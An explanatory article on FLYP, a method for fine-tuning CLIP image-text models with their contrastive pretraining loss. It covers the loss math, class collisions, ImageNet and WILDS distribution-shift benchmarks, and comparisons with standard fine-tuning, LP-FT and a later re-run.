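# Fine-tuning CLIP-style models with their own contrastive pretraining loss

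## Why does fine-tuning a model such as CLIP make it less reliable on unfamiliar images?

Fine-tuning an image-text model such as OpenAI's CLIP means training it further on labelled examples of a particular task. This makes CLIP much more accurate on images that resemble those examples, but often less accurate than before on pictures of the same kinds of object from another source. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses this known weakness with a method called FLYP. The method adapts the model to an image-classification task using the same loss function as CLIP's original training, with short captions built from the class labels.

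### How CLIP classifies images

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder (a convolutional ResNet in some versions, a Vision Transformer in others) turns a picture into a vector, or list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for text. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space, so image and text vectors have the same number of entries. CLIP then scales every vector to length one. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

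Image and text vectors can be compared because they lie in a shared space, but the comparison is meaningful only after training. Each training step uses a batch of N images with their N texts, which gives N × N possible pairings, of which N are real. The contrastive loss falls as the real pairs become more similar relative to the wrong ones. In effect, the model has to pick the right text for each image from all the texts in the batch, and the right image for each text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong texts.

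OpenAI chose the contrastive objective for CLIP because the model trained more efficiently with it. A version that predicted captions word by word learned to recognize ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a baseline that ignored word order, and switching that baseline to the contrastive objective made it four times as efficient.

A model such as CLIP can classify images using only the names of the classes and no labelled images, which is called zero-shot classification. For each class, one writes a prompt such as "a photo of a {class}" and passes it through the text encoder to get a vector. The image encoder turns a new image into a vector, and the prediction is the class whose prompt vector is most similar to it. The prompt vectors form a matrix with one column per class, and multiplying an image vector by that matrix gives one score per class. The final linear layer of an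 ordinary image classifier, its head, computes class scores in the same way. The text encoder therefore supplies a head, called the zero-shot head, that ordinary training would have to learn from examples.

The wording of the prompt affects CLIP's zero-shot accuracy somewhat. A class name alone can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate "crane" classes for the machine and the bird. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by using the template "a photo of a", and another 3.5 by averaging the vectors of 80 different templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network was trained on. Zero-shot CLIP was weak on more specialised tasks, such as classifying satellite images, detecting tumours and recognising traffic signs, so anyone with labelled data for such a task has good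 reason to fine-tune.

### Familiar and unfamiliar test images

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, distinguish two kinds of test data. In-distribution (ID) test data are new samples from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) test data come from a different distribution, but the task is the same. These terms fit CLIP a little awkwardly because the zero-shot model has not trained on the "in-distribution" data. For that reason, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, use "reference" and "shifted" distributions instead. ID and OOD remain the standard terms, and for CLIP they are defined relative to the fine-tuning data, not the 400 million web images used in pretraining.

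The most common ID dataset is ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 categories. Researchers usually pair it with five OOD test sets. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced the one closest to the original, ImageNetV2, which follows ImageNet's collection process as closely as possible. Existing classifiers still lost a significant amount of accuracy on the new images. ImageNet-R contains renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch replaces photographs with sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-A covers 200 classes with unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

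Two more datasets come from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice. One is iWildCam, a collection of 203,029 photographs from camera traps, the heat- or motion-activated cameras that ecologists leave in the field. The task is to identify the species from 182 classes, including an "empty" class that covers about 35% of the photographs. According to *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), about 130,000 training photographs come from 243 cameras, and the OOD test photographs come from 48 others. The background, lighting, angle and mix of animals differ from camera to camera.

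The benchmark uses macro F1 rather than plain accuracy, because a model that always answered "empty" would get about a third of the images right. The F1 score for a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "ocelot" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of real ocelots that it finds). *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) defines macro F1 as the unweighted average of these scores over all classes in the test data. A rare antelope class therefore counts as much as the "empty" class, and the model that always answers "empty" scores close to zero. Macro F1 is noisy, however, because many classes have ten or fewer test images.

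The other dataset, FMoW (Functional Map of the World), contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later, so the model must handle construction and other changes on the ground. *WILDS* divides the images into five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) and reports worst-region accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy in any region. The training data covers all five regions but includes far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Kumar and colleagues used a different split of the same images, training on North America and testing on Africa and Europe, so their FMoW figures are not comparable with those on the *WILDS* split.

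Both datasets are still in use. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) tests a new way of regularising fine-tuning on iWildCam and FMoW, again with CLIP. According to the WILDS website, version 2.0 of the benchmark added unlabelled data but did not change the labelled data or the metrics, so older and newer scores remain comparable.

### The usual ways of fine-tuning

Five methods form the background to FLYP. Those that involve training all use cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct class.

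**Linear probing** freezes the image encoder and trains only a new head on its outputs. This takes little compute and avoids damaging the encoder, but doesn't adapt it to the task.

**Standard fine-tuning** trains the image encoder and the head together. The text encoder plays no part once training has begun.

**L2-SP** is standard fine-tuning with an added penalty on the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights. The weights can still change, but the penalty grows as they move further from their pretrained values.

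**LP-FT** first trains a linear probe, then fine-tunes the encoder and the head from the probe's solution. Kumar and colleagues proposed it to improve robustness, on the theory that the encoder has to change less if the head starts out good.

**Weight interpolation**, which Wortsman and colleagues call WiSE-FT, happens after training. It averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the corresponding weight of the pretrained one, using a mixing coefficient alpha that runs from 0 (the pretrained model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). The result is a single network that runs as fast as either original model. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models fine-tuned on reasoning tasks.

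The way standard fine-tuning initializes the classification head matters for every comparison with FLYP. Traditionally the head starts from random weights, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline. Goyal and colleagues, following Wortsman and colleagues, started from the zero-shot head instead, so their baseline already includes the text encoder's information about the classes.

The choice of head probably makes a large difference to OOD accuracy. Both groups fine-tuned the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet and reached nearly the same ID accuracy, 81.7% with the random head and 81.3% with the zero-shot head. On the four OOD sets they share (all but ObjectNet), the random-head model averaged about 48% and the zero-shot-head model about 55%. The two groups also used different batch sizes and learning-rate searches, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the main experiments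 compare FLYP with the stronger form of standard fine-tuning.

### The drop

Even that stronger form loses accuracy on unfamiliar images. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, standard fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.3% to 81.4% but lowered the average over the five OOD sets from 58.7% to 54.8%. This drop is far larger than the variation of about 0.1 points between their five runs. Goyal and colleagues chose training settings by ID validation accuracy alone, as someone without OOD data would have to.

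The average hides a good deal. Their breakdown by test set, which differs from the headline figures by a tenth of a point after fine-tuning, looks like this:

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | Standard fine-tuning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.3 | 81.3 | +13.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 71.2 | +9.3 |
| ObjectNet | 55.4 | 53.3 | −2.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 46.1 | −2.2 |
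| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 66.1 | −11.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 37.8 | −12.2 |
| Mean of the five OOD sets | 58.7 | 54.9 | −3.8 |

The fine-tuned model kept most of its ImageNet accuracy gain on ImageNetV2, a near-copy of ImageNet. On paintings, sculptures and ImageNet-A's difficult photographs, its accuracy fell by about as much as it had risen on ImageNet. An average that included more near-copies would show no drop, so out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy depends on which shifts one measures.

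By 2022, Wortsman and colleagues had already found almost the same result with the same model. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 81.3% but lowered its average on the five shifts from 58.1% to 53.8%. Most of the difference between the two studies' zero-shot averages comes from ObjectNet, where the choice of class names alone changes zero-shot accuracy by about two points. A larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14 at higher resolution, showed the same pattern, rising from 76.6% to 86.2% on ImageNet and falling from 73.3% to 68.6% on the shifts.

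The drop is also not universal. In the same experiments, ALIGN, a model much like CLIP but with different training data, improved slightly on the shifts after fine-tuning, from 74.6% to 75.0%, and a Vision Transformer pretrained on labelled images gained 4.5 points. BASIC-L, another image-text model, fell from 84.1% to 76.3% on the shifts while gaining 1.9 points on ImageNet, even though its fine-tuning already used a contrastive loss and updated both encoders, as FLYP does. Keeping the pretraining type of loss evidently does not always prevent the drop. Goyal and colleagues note that BASIC-L's developers did not compare this loss with cross-entropy, so it is unclear whether the model would have lost more with cross-entropy.

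On the WILDS datasets, by contrast, fine-tuning CLIP improves performance on unfamiliar images, but far less than on familiar ones. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 is poor at naming animals in camera-trap photographs, with a macro F1 of 8.7 on familiar cameras and 11.0 on new ones. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, standard fine-tuning raised these scores to 48.1 and 35.0. On FMoW, it raised ID accuracy from 20.4% to 68.5% and OOD accuracy in the worst region from 18.7% to 39.2%. Someone who judged the fine-tuned model by its ID score would therefore expect too much of it on unfamiliar images.

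### Where the loss comes from

Fine-tuning makes the model less reliable on unfamiliar images partly because the training loss doesn't measure performance on them. Cross-entropy on ImageNet photographs falls when the model classifies those photographs correctly, regardless of how it handles sculptures. Radford and colleagues suspected that a trained classifier picks up patterns that hold only within its own dataset, which a zero-shot model has had no chance to learn. They had seen a milder drop with the encoder frozen, when a linear classifier trained on their best model's image vectors gained 9.2 points on ImageNet but lost slightly in average accuracy over seven natural distribution shifts. They did not claim to know the cause, and they left open whether full fine-tuning would behave the same way.

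Goyal and colleagues' linear probe scored 57.2% on the five distribution shifts, 1.5 points below the zero-shot model. Only the head had changed, so it must account for all of that loss. Standard fine-tuning lost 3.9 points despite starting from the zero-shot head, which suggests that changes to the encoder also reduce accuracy. Kumar and colleagues argue that training changes the encoder's features for images like the training data but leaves the features for other images largely as they were, so a head fitted to the changed features no longer suits those other images.

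How aggressively CLIP is fine-tuned also affects its reliability on unfamiliar images, and ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to this effect. Among models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on shifted test sets quite well, but this pattern doesn't hold for fine-tuned CLIP models. Wortsman and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. Across a wider range, raising the learning rate from very small to moderate increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy on the shifted sets by 8. Tuning for the best ImageNet accuracy would therefore make the model less accurate on shifted images.

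Kumar and colleagues found that stopping fine-tuning earlier did not close the gap with linear probing, even when they chose each method's learning rate and stopping point using the out-of-distribution test data, which nobody could do in practice. Averaged over ten distribution shifts and several pretrained models, including CLIP, fine-tuning from a random head reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

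## How does fine-tuning with the contrastive loss work, step by step?

FLYP continues CLIP's pretraining on a labelled dataset, replacing web captions with prompts that name each image's class. It adds no new layer to CLIP and, unlike standard fine-tuning, trains both encoders.

### The loss

Suppose a batch contains B images, $I_1$ to $I_B$, and their texts, $T_1$ to $T_B$. The image encoder $f$ and the text encoder $g$ turn them into vectors, and a bar over either letter marks a vector rescaled to length one. The score of image i with text j is the cosine similarity of their vectors divided by a positive number τ, the temperature:

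$$s_{ij} = \frac{\bar f(I_i)\cdot \bar g(T_j)}{\tau}$$

The contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ji}}}$$

The first sum is the image-to-text term. For image i, the fraction is the model's probability for the real text among all the texts in the batch. The negative logarithm of that probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The second sum is the text-to-image term, which does the same calculation for text i and its real image among all the images in the batch. In a table of scores with a row for each image and a column for each text, the image-to-text term compares scores within each row, and the text-to-image term compares them within each column.

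Goyal and colleagues print this formula without the temperature or the factor 1/(2B). *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025), whose method is built on FLYP's code, includes both. The factor only turns a sum into an average. It has almost no effect on training with FLYP's optimiser, AdamW, because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size.

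The temperature matters much more, because cosines only range from −1 to 1. If an image in a batch of 512 has a cosine of 1 with its own text and −1 with the other 511, a model with τ = 1 would still give the real text a probability of only 1.4%. CLIP learned its temperature during pretraining, starting from 0.07, with 1/τ capped at 100. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.05 between two cosines becomes a difference of 5 between scores, which makes one text about 150 times as probable as the other.

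### The training loop

One training step goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of B labelled images from the task's training set.
2. For each image, draw one prompt at random from the templates for its class, all equally likely.
3. Encode the images and the prompts, and compute the B × B table of scores and the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of both encoders, and update both.

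The templates are the ones that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification. ImageNet has 80 of them, so two dog photographs in the same batch usually get different sentences about a dog. Some other datasets have only one template, so every image of a class gets the same text.

At test time, FLYP classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does, but with the fine-tuned image and text encoders. The text encoder produces the class vectors, which do not depend on the image, so they can be computed once and stored. Classifying an image then takes no more computation than with an ordinary linear head.

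Because the class vectors come from a shared network, they cannot change independently. In standard fine-tuning, each column of the head is a separate list of numbers. In FLYP, an update that moves the vector for "a photo of a leopard" changes weights that also produce the vector for "a photo of a jaguar", so it moves the vectors of other classes too, including classes that did not appear in the batch.

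### Batch sizes and other settings

Goyal and colleagues used batches of 512 for ImageNet and 256 for all other datasets, compared with 32,768 in CLIP's pretraining. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which lowers it gradually towards zero. On most datasets, they tried 25 combinations of settings: five learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.000001, each with five strengths of weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at every step) from 0 to 0.4. ImageNet runs take a lot of compute, so they tried only six combinations on that dataset, with learning rates of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001 and weight decay of 0 or 0.1. They ran the same search for the competing methods, and for L2-SP they also searched over the strength of its penalty.

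Goyal and colleagues used in-distribution validation accuracy to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. Where a dataset had no public validation split, they held out a fifth of the training data. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the released training command uses a learning rate of 0.00001 for ten epochs, or about 25,000 steps.

Neighbouring learning rates in this search differ by a factor of ten, which was enough to change OOD accuracy considerably in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments. Some of the OOD difference between two methods could therefore come from the learning rate picked for each.

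The batch size is part of the loss, because it sets how many wrong texts each image is compared with. It matters a lot in pretraining. In *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained two smaller versions of BASIC-L with several batch sizes, adjusting the number of steps so that every model saw the same number of examples. Raising the batch size from 4,096 to 32,768 increased the medium-sized model's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 64.8% to 70.1%.

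Fine-tuning seems less sensitive to batch size, at least over the small range that Goyal and colleagues tested. Halving FLYP's batch size lowered OOD accuracy by 1 point on ImageNet and by half a point on FMoW. ID accuracy on ImageNet stayed about the same, as did both ID and OOD accuracy on iWildCam.

### Training cost

Goyal and colleagues give no training times, but one can estimate FLYP's extra computation by counting operations. Standard fine-tuning runs the image encoder and a linear head that needs almost no computation, while FLYP runs the image encoder and the text encoder. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) lists the operations CLIP needs for a batch of 16 images. With the large ViT-L/14 model, the image encoder takes 2,594 billion and the text encoder 213 billion, so FLYP should need about 8% more computation than standard fine-tuning.

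For the smaller ViT-B/32, the figures are 141 billion and 95 billion. Most FLYP experiments use ViT-B/16, which has the same text encoder but cuts each image into four times as many patches. Its image encoder should therefore need roughly four times as many operations, so FLYP should require about 17% more computation. FLYP also uses more memory, because the optimiser has to track the text encoder's weights too.

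The absolute training time is modest. *Dual Risk Minimization* (2024), which uses FLYP as part of a larger method, reports about 48 minutes per ImageNet epoch for FLYP with ViT-L/14 on two H800 GPUs, so ten epochs would take about eight hours.

When a batch does not fit in memory, the usual remedy with cross-entropy is to split it into smaller pieces, compute the gradient for each piece and add the results. Pham and colleagues explain that this does not work directly for the contrastive loss, which needs the whole table of scores. Splitting a batch of 512 into four would leave each image with 127 other texts instead of 511, which changes the loss. They instead compute the full table first without storing the intermediate results, then recompute those results piece by piece for the gradient. This gives the correct gradient but requires running both encoders forward twice.

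### The link to cross-entropy

The contrastive loss looks quite different from the cross-entropy of an ordinary classifier, but half of it is nearly the same thing. Suppose that each class has only one prompt. All the dog images in a batch then share a single text vector, and an image has one score per class. Write $s_c$ for an image's score with the prompt for class c, y for the image's own class, and $n_c$ for the number of times class c appears in the batch. The denominator of the image-to-text term contains $n_c$ copies of $e^{s_c}$, so the term for this image (leaving out the constant factor) is

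$$\ell = -s_y + \log\sum_{c} n_c\, e^{s_c}$$

where the sum runs over the classes present in the batch. Ordinary cross-entropy is $-s_y + \log\sum_c e^{s_c}$, with the sum over all classes. Since $n_c e^{s_c}$ equals $e^{s_c+\log n_c}$, the same term can take the form

$$\ell = \log n_y + \Big[-(s_y+\log n_y) + \log\sum_{c} e^{\,s_c+\log n_c}\Big]$$

The bracket is cross-entropy over the classes present, with $\log n_c$ added to each score. The $\log n_y$ in front does not depend on the model's weights, so it has no effect on the gradient. Differentiating gives

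$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_c} = p_c \ \text{ for } c \neq y, \qquad p_c = \frac{n_c\, e^{s_c}}{\sum_k n_k\, e^{s_k}}$$

This is the familiar gradient of cross-entropy, except that the probabilities take account of how often each class appears in the batch.

*Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar link for a closely related loss. According to the paper, one direction of the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy if a linear layer replaces the text encoder, the batch is large enough to include every class, and the model uses neither a temperature nor vectors of length one. Strictly, the classes must also be equally common in the batch, so that the added $\log n_c$ is the same for all classes and cancels out.

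On ImageNet, a FLYP batch of 512 drawn evenly from the 1,000 classes contains about 401 distinct classes on average. For a leopard image, the jaguar prompt is in the batch only about 40% of the time, whereas cross-entropy would always compare the two. If FMoW's 62 classes were equally common, its batch of 256 would contain about 61 of them on average, and the image-to-text term would be close to ordinary cross-entropy.

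The weighting by class frequency matters most when a few classes dominate. About 35% of iWildCam's photographs are empty, so a batch of 256 should contain about 90 empty ones. For a photograph of a rare antelope, the prompt for "empty" then appears about 90 times in the denominator, which is equivalent to adding ln 90, or about 4.5, to its score. To keep the loss low, the model has to score the antelope prompt well above the "empty" one. The added 4.5 is absent at test time, so the fine-tuned model should predict "empty" less often than its share of the training data would suggest. This weighting is one candidate explanation for FLYP's gains.

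### What a class collision does

A class collision occurs when a batch contains two images of the same class. The loss then treats the second image's prompt as a wrong match for the first image, even though that prompt names the right class. In an evenly drawn ImageNet batch of 512, about 40% of the images share their class with at least one other. With two equally common classes and a batch of 256, each image shares its class with about 127 others.

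Suppose a batch has four images labeled dog, dog, cat and car, and the first dog image scores 2 with the dog prompt, 1 with cat and 0 with car. Ordinary cross-entropy for this image is −2 + log(e² + e + 1), or about 0.41. The image-to-text term counts the dog prompt twice, so it is −2 + log(2e² + e + 1), or about 0.92. The gradients also differ. Training raises a score if its gradient is negative and lowers it if the gradient is positive.

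| Loss for the first dog image | Value | Gradient on dog score | Gradient on cat score | Gradient on car score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.41 | −0.33 | +0.24 | +0.09 |
| Image-to-text term | 0.92 | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.05 |

The collision makes the loss larger but the gradient smaller. Of the 0.92 loss, log 2 (about 0.69) is a constant that training cannot remove, because the model cannot distinguish two identical prompts. The gradient is smaller because the image's own copy of the dog prompt contributes −0.60 and the other copy contributes +0.40, which leaves −0.20. This sum can never be positive, since $p_y$ is at most 1, so in the image-to-text term a collision weakens the pull towards the right class but does not reverse it.

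Duplicates of a wrong class have the opposite effect. If the labels were dog, cat, cat and car, the same scores would give a gradient of −0.47 on the dog score, stronger than with cross-entropy.

In a balanced two-class dataset, these effects cancel. Each class appears about 128 times in a batch of 256, so both scores increase by the same amount and the gradient is that of ordinary two-class cross-entropy. But the image-to-text term cannot fall below about log 128, or 4.9, even for a perfect classifier, so someone watching the training loss could easily conclude that the model was learning nothing.

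With several templates per class, the two dog images would usually have different sentences, so the cancellation would be only partial. Training would then pull the first image towards its own sentence and push it away from the other image's sentence. Since FLYP draws the sentences at random, these pushes should largely average out over many steps.

### The text-to-image term

The other half of the loss, the text-to-image term, compares all the images in the batch as matches for a given prompt. Cross-entropy has no equivalent term because it scores each image separately.

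In the earlier batch of dog, dog, cat and car, suppose the first dog image again scores 2 with the dog prompt, the second dog image scores 1, and the cat and car images score 0. The dog prompt appears twice, once for each dog image, so it contributes two text-to-image terms. The gradient of their sum is +0.22 for the first dog image's score, −0.55 for the second's, and +0.17 for each of the other two. Training on these two terms alone would lower the score of the dog image that already matches well and raise the score of the other dog image. With one prompt per class, the text-to-image loss is lowest when all the images of a class match its prompt equally well and the remaining images match it badly.

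For the first dog image, the +0.22 from this term nearly cancels the −0.20 from the image-to-text term, so the complete loss barely changes that image's dog score and acts mainly on the second dog image. Yang and colleagues describe this half of their loss as a regulariser that draws images of a class towards its text and helps prevent overfitting.

### Two ways of removing collisions

Masking is one of two obvious ways to correct for collisions. It leaves the other images' prompts for the same class out of the denominator. In the dog example, this would bring the image-to-text term back to cross-entropy's values of 0.41 and −0.33. Goyal and colleagues tried masking on a two-class dataset, where it slightly lowered accuracy.

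The other way is to count every same-class pair as a correct match, as Yang and colleagues do. Their loss averages the log-probability over all the correct texts for an image, and over all the correct images for a text. It differs from FLYP's loss only when the templates vary. If each class has a single prompt, the two losses are equal. In the image-to-text direction, the correct texts for an image are all identical, so their average is the same as the value for any one of them. In the text-to-image direction, summing over the copies of a prompt gives the same total in both losses.

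### Precedents

Yang and colleagues published their loss eight months before FLYP. They used it to train models from scratch on a mix of labelled and captioned images. They turned labels into prompts with CLIP's templates, drawing one template at random for each image, as FLYP does. Goyal and colleagues do not cite this work, but they acknowledge several other precedents.

Khosla and others introduced supervised contrastive learning in 2020. It also uses class labels to decide which pairs should match, but both members of a pair are images, so it needs no text encoder. Other researchers have since used contrastive losses to fine-tune language models and image-only models. Goyal and colleagues also mention T5, a language model from 2019 whose developers put pretraining and all later tasks into the same text-to-text format.

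The closest precedent cited is by Pham and colleagues. They continued the contrastive training of the finished BASIC models, including BASIC-L, on labelled ImageNet images, with the class names as texts. They wanted to test how ImageNet's labels affect robustness, and they avoided a separate linear classifier because it might behave differently from a zero-shot one. They trained on 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the labelled images. More labelled data raised accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on all the shifted test sets except ImageNetV2. In the worst case, a gain of 3 points on ImageNet came with a loss of 8.3 points on ImageNet-R.

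Pham and colleagues doubt that this is simple overfitting to a small dataset, since the models became less robust as the amount of data grew. They also warn that the experiment shows only a correlation. Goyal and colleagues could not run the missing comparison with cross-entropy because the BASIC models are not public.

Given these precedents, Goyal and colleagues do not present the procedure as new. Their claimed contribution is showing, by comparison, that such a simple method outperforms more complicated ways of fine-tuning CLIP.

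## How much does it gain on ImageNet and its shifted variants?

On ImageNet, FLYP beats standard fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 by about 1.2 percentage points, and two research groups have measured nearly the same gain. The gain on the shifted test sets is much less certain. It was 5.4 points in the original experiment and 1.9 in a later re-run with the same model.

### The original experiment

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with each method, tuning on ID validation data alone, and tested it on the five shifted sets. These are the results before any averaging with the pretrained weights:

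| Method | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 |
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 |
| L2-SP | 81.6 | 57.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 |

The 95% confidence intervals over five runs extend at most 0.1 points either way, so FLYP's ID gain over standard fine-tuning is real. The gain is modest, at about 600 more correct answers on ImageNet's usual 50,000 evaluation images, but large compared with the differences among the other methods. Standard fine-tuning, L2-SP and LP-FT are within 0.4 points of one another, and FLYP is 0.8 points above the best of them.

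On the shifted sets, FLYP recovers all the accuracy that standard fine-tuning loses and scores 1.5 points above the zero-shot model. LP-FT also does this, and its average is 0.3 points higher than FLYP's. That lead is too small to mean much. It is less than 0.2 points in the same paper's breakdown by test set, and the learning rate chosen for each method could easily make a bigger difference.

The abstract is more favorable to FLYP, reporting that it beats LP-FT by more than one point both ID and OOD, averaged over ImageNet and the two WILDS datasets. The OOD lead depends on weight interpolation, and without it the two methods are level OOD.

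### Results on each shifted set

The averages hide some large differences between the test sets:

| Test set | LP-FT (%) | FLYP (%) | FLYP minus zero-shot | FLYP minus standard fine-tuning | FLYP minus LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.1 | 73.0 | +11.1 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| ObjectNet | 58.2 | 58.7 | +3.3 | +5.4 | +0.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.3 | 49.6 | +1.3 | +3.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.5 | 71.4 | −6.3 | +5.3 | −2.1 |
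| ImageNet-A | 47.6 | 48.1 | −1.9 | +10.3 | +0.5 |

FLYP beats standard fine-tuning on all five sets. The gain is smallest on ImageNetV2, where standard fine-tuning already did well, and largest on ImageNet-A, which accounts for about two-fifths of the average gain. Perhaps training with cross-entropy on ImageNet causes CLIP to make some of the same mistakes as the ResNet-50 used to select ImageNet-A's photographs, though this experiment cannot show that.

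LP-FT is more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two sets of artwork and other renditions, while FLYP is more accurate on the three sets of photographs. On this evidence, someone who expects drawings or paintings at test time would choose LP-FT despite its lower ImageNet accuracy.

FLYP's average lead over the zero-shot model on the shifted sets comes entirely from ImageNetV2, a near-copy of ImageNet. On the other four sets, FLYP averages 0.9 points below the zero-shot model. It loses 6.3 points on ImageNet-R, though standard fine-tuning loses much more.

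### A model with different pretraining data

Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison with a ViT-B/16 that other researchers had trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions. This makes it less likely that FLYP's gains depend on something peculiar to OpenAI's private training data. They report the same pattern, except that FLYP now slightly outperforms LP-FT on the shifted sets even without interpolation. They plot this result without a table of scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

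### A re-run with the same model

The closest thing to a replication is *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023). It introduces CaRot, which adds two terms to FLYP's loss, and compares it with FLYP and several other methods that the team trained themselves. Each method ran for ten epochs on ImageNet with batches of 512. The learning rate was 0.00001 for FLYP and 0.00003 for standard fine-tuning, which again started from the zero-shot head. LP-FT spent its first five epochs training a randomly initialized head on the frozen encoder, so it trained the encoder for only five epochs.

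They did this for three sizes of CLIP. In the table, OOD is the mean across the same five shifted sets as before, and all figures are percentages. The ViT-L/14 columns follow the labels in the paper's appendix, which conflict with those in its main text.

| Method | ResNet-50 ID | ResNet-50 OOD | ViT-B/16 ID | ViT-B/16 OOD | ViT-L/14 ID | ViT-L/14 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.83 | 42.52 | 68.33 | 58.39 | 75.55 | 70.93 |
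| Standard fine-tuning | 76.21 | 41.97 | 81.53 | 57.50 | 84.74 | 64.11 |
| LP-FT | 76.25 | 41.62 | 82.47 | 59.92 | 85.26 | 65.98 |
| FLYP | 76.16 | 42.70 | 82.69 | 59.40 | 86.19 | 71.44 |

For ViT-B/16, the ImageNet result closely matches the original, with FLYP again 1.2 points above standard fine-tuning. On the shifted variants, FLYP gains only 1.9 points, about a third of the original 5.4.

Almost all of this difference comes from the baseline, standard fine-tuning. This comparison excludes ObjectNet because even the zero-shot model's score on it differs between the two studies. On the other four sets, FLYP averaged 60.5% in Goyal and colleagues' experiment and 60.6% in the re-run. Standard fine-tuning averaged 55.3% in the original experiment and 58.7% in the re-run.

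The learning rate is the most obvious explanation for the gap, though this is a guess. The re-run used 0.00003, which was not among the three values that Goyal and colleagues tried on ImageNet. If they chose the highest of those, 0.0001, for the original baseline because it gave the best ID validation accuracy, that could account for much of the gap, since the learning rate strongly affected OOD accuracy in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments. Either way, 5.4 points looks like a generous estimate of what FLYP adds to well-tuned standard fine-tuning of this model.

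The comparison with LP-FT is even less clear. In the table above, LP-FT is half a point ahead of FLYP on the shifted sets for ViT-B/16. A second table from Oh and colleagues compares more methods on the same sets, excluding ObjectNet. On those four sets, LP-FT averages 61.3% in the first table but 59.4% in the second, while FLYP's scores are identical in both and average 60.6%. LP-FT is therefore 0.7 points ahead of FLYP in the first table and 1.2 points behind in the second. These results give no good reason to prefer either method for OOD accuracy on ViT-B/16.

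### Smaller and larger models

With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, FLYP performs about the same as standard fine-tuning. Its ID accuracy is within 0.1 points, and its OOD accuracy is 0.7 points higher. More than half of that OOD gain comes from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rises from 18.1% to 20.1%. On ImageNet-R, FLYP scores 51.6%, one point better than standard fine-tuning but 9 points worse than the zero-shot model.

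On ViT-L/14, the largest of the three models, FLYP is far ahead of both cross-entropy methods, but its exact margin over standard fine-tuning is unclear because the paper labels the two methods inconsistently. The main table gives standard fine-tuning 85.26% ID and 65.98% OOD, and LP-FT 84.74% and 64.11%. In the appendix, the two methods' scores are swapped. Their calibration errors are swapped too, so the mistake must be in the labels and not in a single score.

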